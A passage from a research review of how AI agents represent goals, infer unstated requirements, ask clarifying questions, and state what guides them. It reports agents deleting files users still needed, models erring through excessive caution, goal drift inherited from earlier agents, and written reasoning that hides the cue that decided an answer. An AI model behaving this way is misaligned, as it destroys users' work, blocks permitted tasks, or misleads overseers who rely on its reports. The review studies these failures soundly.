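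The purpose is the same in every episode, but the layout is new and the agent has to discover it. The researchers trained a recurrent network with 512 memory units by a model-free method, so it had no built-in model of the environment to plan with. They also trained it to report its position relative to its starting point.

The agents began each episode by walking in loops out from the start and back, each in a new direction. Later they mostly walked directly between feeding places they had found. Agents without a memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. To see what influenced the choice of feeding place, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen many cows, and to a lesser extent avoided places where they had met predators. The model accounted for only a small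 part of the variation in their choices, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.12.

Simple linear probes of the agent's memory could estimate its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, more accurately than a baseline that used its average movement. In an article with the same title as the original paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning. They acknowledge that an agent walking towards food could instead be deciding from moment to moment or following a simple rule.

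The evidence for planning is weaker than the researchers suggest. An agent's present position is a good predictor of where it will be in 50 steps, especially if it regularly returns to the start. An agent far to the east is likely to go west next, whether or not it has a plan. A baseline of average movement doesn't account for this, but a probe given only the agent's true position would. The probes also stopped doing better than the baseline when the researchers no longer trained the agents to report their position. The agents then did worse in large arenas, so the position information probably helped them, but reward alone had not produced it.

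The researchers changed the agents' design and training, but didn't alter activations during an episode, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. The ForageWorld results are therefore evidence for a shared memory that influences many later choices, but they don't establish that this memory contains a plan or a separate state for the next destination. Testing that would require an intervention, such as replacing the remembered location of one feeding place with that of another.

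### Tasks inferred from examples in a prompt

Language models can also infer a task without anyone naming it. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will usually answer "Yellow". Its weights don't change as it answers, so it must have worked out from the two examples that it should name a colour. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian account of this ability. The idea is that a document normally keeps to one topic and style, so a network that predicts the next word has to infer these from the text so far. It can then treat a list of examples as a document with one underlying concept $c$. For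 a new input $x$ after examples $D$, an ideal model would answer $y$ with probability

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x, D)$$

The second factor is a posterior over concepts, which is the probability of each concept given the evidence, like the probability that a folder is a scratch folder. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text in which every document had a hidden concept, and the networks learned from examples by inferring the concept. But their answers depended on the order of the examples, which wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner that treated the examples as independent. Larger models also depart from the ideal. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models of the time failed a test similar to the earlier one for predictable changes of opinion.

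The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but not where in the model the inferred concept is. Two studies from October 2023 looked for it in the activations.

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) extracted a task from a model's activations. They gave the model some examples followed by an input such as "Plum →", and recorded the activations at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave it a different input without examples, such as "Corn →", and replaced the activations at its arrow with the recorded ones. The recorded activations came from processing "Plum", so they couldn't contain corn's color. If the model still answered "Yellow", they must have contained information about the task.

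The researchers tested this on 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and the capitals of countries. With the transplanted vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10 to 20% when they had neither examples nor a vector. The vector also usually overrode conflicting examples in the prompt. When the examples called for the past tense but the researchers inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

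Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words in a transformer. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they gave the model prompts in which they had shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In a model called GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects across all tasks and added up their averages:

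$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. Adding this "function vector" to the activations at the end of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the larger Llama 2 model. These figures cover only inputs that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

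The vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced it with one that favoured the same top 100 words, accuracy on finding opposites fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. The original vector also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts. With the vector for translating into French, GPT-J sometimes translated a whole sentence, although the examples had contained only single words.

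Both studies support a separable task representation, because researchers could change the task without changing the input, and the model then applied the new task to words it hadn't seen paired with that task. The tasks also share structure, since the same few heads carry the information for many of them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) connects such interventions to the Bayesian account by treating both examples and steering as influences on the model's inference about hidden concepts. In the folder example, reading a file name and editing $L$ would both change the agent's estimate of what kind of folder it is in.

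A separable task is not necessarily a goal. The tasks in these experiments are rules for turning one word into another, and they specify no outcome that the model might fail to reach and then pursue by another route. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure in the model rather than performing the task. A defender of the skill view could accept this and say that the vector selects one of many skilled responses. The models are also several years old, and the tasks are far simpler than the requirements users leave out of their requests to agents.

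### Where one vector is not enough

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a useful standard for these experiments. A task vector has formed only if inserting it works nearly as well as giving the examples and better than giving none. By this standard, a single vector often fails on tasks with two parts. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of words and had it perform a task on the last word. They tested three ways of conveying the task: ten examples, a function vector extracted from such examples, and a vector built by arithmetic. To build the vector for naming the last country's capital, they added the vector for "copy the last word" to the one for "name the capital of the first country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first word".

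| Task, applied to the last word in a list | Ten examples | One extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector for capitals worked better than the examples themselves. In that case, "choose the last word" and "name the capital" behaved like separate parts that can combine into a new task, as Abel and Ho expect goals to do. For plurals and the past tense, the model could clearly infer the task from examples, but neither vector contained most of what it inferred. The rest may be in other heads, at other words in the prompt, or in how the model compares the new input with each example.

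*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests a reason. It conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. It also cites evidence that vectors work better when researchers combine activations from several layers and several arrows, which suggests that the final arrow alone can miss part of the task. If the conjecture is right, one vector should be enough when every example demonstrates the same simple rule. It may fail when each example supplies a different piece of the task, as when a team uses an arbitrary code letter for each of its 20 clients. Averaging the 20 examples could mix up the client-letter pairs, so the model would do better to look back at the one it needs.

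A prompt can also support more than one task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that language models can learn several tasks from the same prompt in superposition, holding them all at once. To get a clean vector for a single task, the researchers averaged across 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of that task. An agent working in a folder rarely gets such consistent evidence. After seeing one draft and one other file, it should be equally prepared for the folder to be a scratch folder or an archive. A vector extracted then would have to represent the agent's uncertainty as well as the two tasks.

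## What language-model agents do with goals and with requirements left unsaid

A task vector encodes a simple rule that is clear from a few examples. But someone who asks an agent to clear a folder gives no examples, so the agent has to infer the unstated requirements from the situation. Researchers know far more about how often language-model agents succeed at this than about how they do it.

### Four kinds of unstated requirement

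Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built their benchmark, Implicit Intelligence, from 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each scenario belongs to one of four groups:

- Implicit reasoning (70 scenarios): the obvious action isn't enough. Someone who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through.
- Catastrophic risk (56 scenarios): the obvious action could do permanent damage, as when an agent deletes files that have no backup.
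- Privacy and security (46 scenarios): the obvious action would reveal too much. Before an agent forwards a project's emails to a new vendor, it should remove internal comments about pricing.
- Accessibility (33 scenarios): the user has needs that the agent can discover. For a user with impaired vision, setting up a video call includes choosing larger text.

A text file lists the apps in each scenario, their settings and some hidden rules. A language model (Claude Opus 4.5) uses the file to work out what each action does. The agent receives the request and a list of possible actions, but must look up the current settings. It can take up to 50 steps and can't ask the user questions. Another model, GPT-5.2, checks the record of the agent's actions against a list of criteria, typically three to five, and the agent passes only if it meets them all.

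In one scenario, two colleagues want to listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent should set the phone to play both stereo channels in each earbud and centre the left-right balance, which starts far to the right. Across 11 models, 89% combined the channels but only 11% also centred the balance. One successful agent found both problems by checking the audio settings after connecting the earbuds.

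In the original comparison of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro ranked first, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's online leaderboard, dated March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%. Models released since then may do better, but progress has not been steady. GPT-5.4 passed 27.3%, fewer than the 44.9% passed by the older GPT-5.

The leading model met 75.3% of the criteria on average. If it missed criteria independently, it would pass between 24% and 43% of scenarios with three to five criteria. It passed more than that, so its misses must cluster in certain scenarios. One forgotten look-up could cause several mistakes, or some scenarios may be harder than others.

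More time to reason made little difference, changing the models' pass rates by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points, well within the margins of error. (The leaderboard's text mentions a gain of 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its table shows a slight fall, from 28.3% to 27.8%.) Dreyfus's relevance argument is one possible explanation, because longer reasoning about a deletion doesn't help an agent that never thinks of backups.

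Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts in which an agent met some criteria but not others. Often the agent had acted without checking the situation first. For example, when a user wanted captions during a lecture that was streaming from a phone to an Apple TV, agents turned on the phone's captions, although the Apple TV had its own caption settings. Agents made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved a second device. When archiving old documents, 68% of agents skipped the check that would have shown which ones were awaiting legal review.

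The leaderboard page describes a case similar to the shared-folder case. A user asks an agent to delete old interview recordings, and four of the six are past the 90-day retention limit. Two of those four are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and deleted only the two expired recordings that weren't attached to unfinished tasks, while GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by date and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash passed only 30.2% of the scenarios overall, so an agent with a higher score can still miss a requirement that a weaker agent handles.

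Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate of 53% doesn't mean that it misses something in half of ordinary requests, because the scenarios were selected partly for difficulty. A model drafted each one, an agent attempted it, and if the agent succeeded, the model revised the scenario to make the agent fail. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. This selection may also favour later models, whose failures played no part in it.

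Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers and so gains from evidence that agents need better training. Their paper was on the ICML 2026 poster programme, but independent studies are better evidence for the general finding.

### Noticing a constraint or just being careful

An agent may avoid deleting a file that has no backup because it noticed that the backup is missing, or because it hesitates over every deletion. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by testing each constraint with a pair of questions. A person who wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away should drive, because the car has to be there. If he only wants to buy a gift card there, he should walk. A model that has learned to prefer driving gets the first question right and the second one wrong.

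For each model, they measured how often it chose the action that respects the constraint, both when the constraint applied ($p_A$) and when it did not ($p_R$). The difference is the model's selectivity:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

The main test used 100 pairs of questions that differed by only a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" meant the object was no longer too heavy to carry. Selectivity is the rate at which a model respects the constraint when it applies, minus the rate when it doesn't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always plays safe scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 (100% minus 18%), GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 (92% minus 31%), and the human raters scored 0.87. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues had used the same ratings to choose the questions.

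So the best models noticed most of these constraints, and most of their mistakes came from excessive caution. A benchmark that only includes cases where a constraint applies can't detect such mistakes. For the interview recordings, researchers could remove the two reminders and check whether the agent deletes all four old files.

Li and colleagues also measured how a constraint competes with a habit. They asked seven open models about a car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated each model's preference for walking straight after the question, as $s = \ln\big(P(\text{walk})/P(\text{drive})\big)$. For comparison, they asked about walking to a coffee shop. A model that had worked out why the car was needed should prefer driving at every distance. Instead, each model's preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as its preference for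 walking to the coffee shop, only from a lower level:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Six models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, because their shift $\delta$ was too small to outweigh the short distance. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9. Adding its average shift of −2.5 gives about −1.6, or odds of roughly 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

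The skill view would predict this result, a fixed amount subtracted from a habit, because the need for the car acts as one more cue among several. An agent that checked whether each option would lead to a clean car should rule out walking at any distance. But the models could not reason in writing before this measurement, and Li and colleagues make claims only about behaviour. The results also concern single answers, whereas an agent can look things up before it acts.

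### Not noticing, not acting and not asking

An agent may have deleted the two recordings the user still needed because it never thought to check the reminders. It may have seen the reminders and deleted the files anyway, as the chess network passed over moves its earlier layers had found. Or it may have been unsure and failed to ask. The files are lost in all three cases, but the agents differ in what they registered and need different training.

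*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates two steps a model has to take. It must recognise that the information it has doesn't settle the answer, then choose an action that would narrow the possibilities. A model may instead assume a value for something it never looked up. Its confident answer then shows no sign of the gap, and users rarely know what information the model lacked.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), conducted independently at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether agents notice missing information, ask about it and use the answers. The researchers took 500 descriptions of software problems and had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each, leaving out important details. A coding agent received either version at random and could question a simulated user who had the full description. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions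 encouraged questions. The table gives the share of shortened descriptions that prompted no questions ("missed") and the share of full descriptions that prompted some ("needless").

| Model | Missed, neutral instructions | Needless, neutral instructions | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
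| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions, so it could tell the two versions apart better than its behaviour under neutral instructions suggested. Either it had noticed some gaps without asking about them, or it looked for gaps only when the instructions made them seem important. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so its behaviour doesn't show what it noticed.

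In another test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many problems with the short descriptions as with the full ones, while Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many. Qwen 3 Coder obtained the most information but often searched the code for file locations that the user had just given it, which shows that an agent can have a fact in its input and still not use it. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

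These models are now old, and the shortened descriptions contained fewer technical details than real vague requests do, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. Some agents also succeeded without asking. Qwen 3 Coder seems to have filled in missing details from memory, which doesn't require understanding what the user wants. The researchers mention leaked training data as one possible reason for such successes.

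A study with a newer model provides similar evidence. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined how three junior researchers reworded their questions to a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the original lacked, most often about its scope, such as the period or place of interest. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from established test questions, for example by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers".

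The three agents that Wen and colleagues tested, one of them based on GPT-5.4, wrote reports that met the original need less well, although the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. Someone who checked only the citations would miss the problem. The agents struggled to recognise that anything was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking. Their searches also used fewer words from the question and more words that had not appeared in the question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues infer that the agents filled the gaps with assumptions learned in training. Such assumptions will often be right for a typical user and wrong for an unusual one, much as heading for the corner usually led the mouse to the cheese.

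Failing to ask is not always a mistake. Suppose that the agent's best guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, that a wrong guess costs $L$, and that a question which would settle the matter costs $c$. The agent should then ask if

$$p\,L > c$$

If there is a 5% chance that a deletion destroys two hours of a colleague's work, the expected loss is six minutes, so a question that takes her two minutes is worth asking. The same question isn't worth asking about a temporary file with a 0.1% chance of mattering. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from the instructions for long tasks, concludes that current agents lack robust ways to recognise missing information and to judge whether a question justifies the interruption. It adds that an agent can sometimes find the information by exploring, for instance by listing a folder's contents. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analyses which missing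 information affects success across 700 software tasks and uses rewards to train agents to ask better questions.

Most of the details these three studies removed were ones the user had in mind and could have stated. Leaving them out is therefore closer to making an unclear request than to relying on the shared expectation that nobody wants to lose a contract. Asking better questions wouldn't help an agent that never thought of that expectation.

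### Distraction and drift

Agents can also stray from a stated goal. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, cross mazes drawn in text, with instructions that named the goal square and asked for the shortest route. The model picked up a key in 17% of runs, although there was no door to open. Across all these runs, it reached the goal 98.9% of the time and only about 3% of its moves were off the shortest route, but 75% of those wrong moves went towards the key. In another maze, one of two equally short routes led past a key, and the agent picked it up 67.3% of the time.

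Arghal and colleagues call the key an "implicit goal", but "goal-like distractor" is a better description because collecting it achieved nothing in these mazes. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agent may instead have been following its instructions where they no longer applied. These described at length how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the test with a useless object that isn't mentioned in the instructions would help to separate the two explanations.

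In longer tasks, an agent may gradually stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found that this can happen over long contexts when something in the environment pushes the agent towards a different goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) follows up with more recent models, which had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. They mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of returning to the original goal.

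The result makes more sense if the agent infers what it should be doing from everything in its input. Past actions would then be evidence about the task, just as drafts are evidence that a folder is for scratch work. If the agent instead held its goal in a separate state that only the instruction could set, another agent's record shouldn't have changed that goal. However, the agent may have repeated a pattern of trades without inferring any goal. Researchers could test this by changing the market so that the weaker agent's goal required trades missing from its record. The agent should make those trades if it had adopted the goal, but not if it was only copying.

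*Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that agents may confuse a means with the end it serves. An agent assigned a research project might come to treat a thorough literature review as its main purpose. Similarly, if one folder agent deletes hundreds of large files and leaves the job half done, its successor might conclude that the job is to delete large files.

### Inside an agent that crosses a maze

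Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map of the maze in GPT-OSS-20B's activations. They recorded activations at the markers that end the prompt, just before the model begins its written reasoning. They then trained probes to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A non-linear probe was about 70% accurate and a linear one about 39%.

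The non-linear probe recovered an imprecise map of the maze. It rarely missed the goal, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess at the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes. It was worst at finding walls. The probe may have computed part of the map itself, because it had 1,024 hidden units, about as many as a probe that Hewitt and Liang found could largely memorise random labels. The prompt also contained the entire maze, so the result shows only that information about the maze reached these positions. The Sokoban networks needed more than this to predict their own future moves.

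Next, the researchers tested whether the agent's moves fitted the decoded map. If the agent misplaced the goal, it might make a move that was wrong in the real maze but right on its own map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

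Their other figures weaken this conclusion. Averaged over the five maze sizes, about 87% of the agent's moves were optimal in the real maze, so the real maze predicted its moves better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right in the real maze for the smallest mazes and 61.1% for the largest. In those sizes, only 48.3% and 60.1% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. The researchers suggest that picking one square for the agent and one for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but some improvement is automatic because more moves then count as correct.

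Activation patching is a more direct test of whether the model uses the map. The researchers paired small mazes that required different moves and copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. They patched activations at the markers where they had found the map and at the maze squares in the prompt. The agent's move never changed in 456 attempts.

This negative result doesn't undermine the evidence for the rough map, but it removes the main reason for thinking that the agent uses the map to navigate. The model can attend to the maze in the prompt at any point, so the map at the closing markers may play no part in its choice. Arghal and colleagues favor the explanation that the relevant information is spread over many layers, so changing one has no effect. This is also possible, because they tested only three layers, each on its own.

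Patching all the layers at once did change the agent's moves, but this is hard to interpret. Replacing every layer's activations at the squares of the maze is almost the same as showing the model the other maze. Doing so just before the answer may only copy the decision. (The study's main text says that patching all layers worked only at these places, while its appendix says that it always worked.)

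The clearest finding is that the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the model's written reasoning to 60% after it, while a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (random guessing would give 25%). The rise isn't surprising, because by the end of its reasoning the model has usually settled on a move and may have written it down. Longer sequences became harder to predict. The probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning, and did worse after it. Chance is also a low standard for longer sequences, since an agent that has just moved right will often move right again.

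The agent could see the whole of each maze, so these tests also didn't require the kind of exploration that the iPhone scenarios depend on. In informal tests, the researchers hid the parts of the maze that the agent hadn't yet approached. GPT-OSS-20B then ran into walls and returned to known dead ends. The much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked needlessly, and its written reasoning was mostly about the next step and left out what it had already tried.

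### Planning a rhyme and calling a tool

The best evidence that a language model represents an outcome and works towards it comes from a study of rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its activations contained features (patterns with recognisable meanings) for "rabbit" and "habit".

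The researchers then changed those activations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although this no longer rhymed. The model changed the words leading up to the last word as well as the last word itself. This is close to the test of giving the charging robot a new destination, because the feature specified an outcome that didn't exist yet, and changing it redirected several later choices.

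However, a word at the end of a line is a small, short-lived goal, and it serves a larger one, writing a rhyming couplet, that came from the prompt. The experiment shows that language models can work towards an outcome they represent, but not that an agent clearing a folder represents the goal "nobody loses work".

Later studies examine agents that use tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares closely matched requests and finds a direction in the activations that controls whether a model calls a tool. The same direction works for different tools and subjects. The standing instructions around a request make the model inclined to call a tool, and the content of the request can suppress this. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but it doesn't explain the failures on the iPhone, where the agents called tools readily but didn't call the one that would have revealed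 the reminders or the second screen. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) is a case study of another kind of failure, in which agents hallucinate elements of web pages.

No study of model internals seems to have explained yet why agents meet or miss the unstated requirements in Implicit Intelligence. Such a study could start with two versions of the interview recordings scenario, one in which an unfinished task needs a file and one in which the task is complete. Researchers would look for an internal state that differs between the versions, swap it between them, and see whether the agent keeps or deletes the file. They would then need to test the same change on contracts and photographs to see whether it affects a general concern about losing work or only a response to reminders. GPT-OSS-20B is a poor subject because it passes only 9.8% of the scenarios,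 which leaves few successes to explain. DeepSeek R1, the best open model on Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's leaderboard, passes 34.6%.

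## Whether agents can state what guides them

Asking an agent why it kept an old interview recording might be the quickest way to learn that an unfinished task needs it. But a language model can always produce an answer, and a plausible reason may have nothing to do with what the model did. People, too, act on much that they cannot put into words.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi did the most to make this last idea known. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) says he knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot explain how he keeps his balance. He later stated the general claim as "we can know more than we can tell". The essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that Polanyi himself admitted it is hard to say exactly what this means.

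Polanyi's explanation depends on the difference between what a person attends to and what she attends from. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the whole face. She relies on the eyes, the mouth and the distances between them without attending to them, and would struggle to list them. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi calls the parts she relies on the proximal term and the whole they form the distal term. She could notice some of these clues if she tried, such as something at the edge of her vision, but she can never experience others on their own. For example, she experiences the contractions of her eye muscles only through how an object looks to her.

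Polanyi's use of "tacit" concerns what a person can put into words, whereas Davies's concerns the structure behind her behaviour, whether or not she can report it. For example, an employee might use dates, file names and half-finished drafts to recognise at a glance that a folder belongs to a live project, but mention only the dates when asked how she knew.

Polanyi's claim raises the question of whether a language model can state the information that guides its actions, which experiments can address. A model might be able to state a fact about one file but not the habit that made the fact relevant.

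### Describing a policy that nobody stated

Researchers can test whether a model can describe its own habits by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples that all follow one unstated policy, then asking it what it tends to do. The folder agent might train on a thousand clear-outs in which it spares every signed document, although no text in the training data mentions signatures. Betley and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Tell me about yourself* that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) examines how little is needed for this ability to appear.

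An agent can correctly describe what guides it without any self-knowledge. If it has just cleared a folder in the same conversation, it can infer its policy from the record of its actions, as any reader could. It could also guess, because most assistants are careful with contracts. A good test therefore starts a fresh conversation and compares two copies of the model, one trained to spare signed documents and the other to delete them. If each copy describes its own policy correctly, guessing from what assistants usually do can't explain both descriptions.

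In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted themselves better than the others did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Since both sets of models had learned from the same data, the researchers conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

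This is good evidence that self-prediction uses more than the training data, but a model could predict its own behavior without knowing its policy. A folder agent could predict that it would keep "contract_signed.pdf" by processing the imaginary file just as it would a real one and reporting the result. The prediction would be correct, but the agent would have no information about why it would keep the file. The researchers also leave more complex scenarios to later work, and clearing a real folder is one of them.

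### Whether written reasoning mentions the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for reasons there without asking separately. Researchers call this reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model can state what guided its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then justify it on other grounds.

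Counting every switch that follows a hint can understate how often models acknowledge the hint's influence, because models sometimes change their answers between runs anyway. Suppose a model switches its answer after a hint in 40 of 100 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The model seems to acknowledge the hint a quarter of the time. But if 10 of the 40 switches would have happened without the hint, the model had no influence to acknowledge in those cases. The hint caused only 30 switches, and if all 10 mentions were among those 30, the rate is a third.

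Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with no hints added. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two questions that contradict each other and justifying each answer differently. For instance, a folder agent might say yes when asked whether file A is older than file B and again when asked whether B is older than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and a general tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than either argument does. In this study, models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

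*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar result for three reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1. They were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only hints about what the user would like to hear. The paper also reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. Such omissions are the more serious problem for agents, because every sentence in a folder agent's reasoning may be true while the feature that decided the matter is missing. Faithfulness may also depend on which text researchers read. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that a model's thinking drafts may be more faithful than its visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about open-weight models whose thinking and final answers differ in faithfulness.

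Other experiments alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* describes how Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because the model may have been able to solve the problem without writing anything down. In that case, the text could describe the method accurately and still be unnecessary. The paper also reports the more general criticism that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not its internal processing.

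### Information that is ready for words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for information that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

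$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text. The fraction describes how a small change to $h_{\ell,t}$ alters the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say the top-scoring words. Without the averaging, the scores would also reflect how the model used the activation in one particular text.

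Each word has its own direction in the activations at each layer. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the patterns that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most. These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers then swapped directions. If an activation scored 5 for "soccer" and 0 for "rugby", the swap would change these scores to 0 and 5 and leave everything else unchanged. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the swap changed its answer from "soccer" to "rugby". This was expected, since they had built the lens from effects on words. A second test was more informative because it showed how little the rest of the activation mattered. They took the model's full internal pattern for a concept and separated the part inside the J-space, about 6 or 7% of the pattern's variance, from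 the remainder. Swapping the J-space part, scaled up to equal strength, put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

The same directions also represent reasoning steps that never appear in the output. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to represent "spider" without writing the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

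Much of the model's processing does not use the J-space. In one experiment, the model read passages in a language that the text never named, and the name of that language was swapped for another. The table shows the result for a passage in Spanish.

| Task | Before the swap | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
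| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

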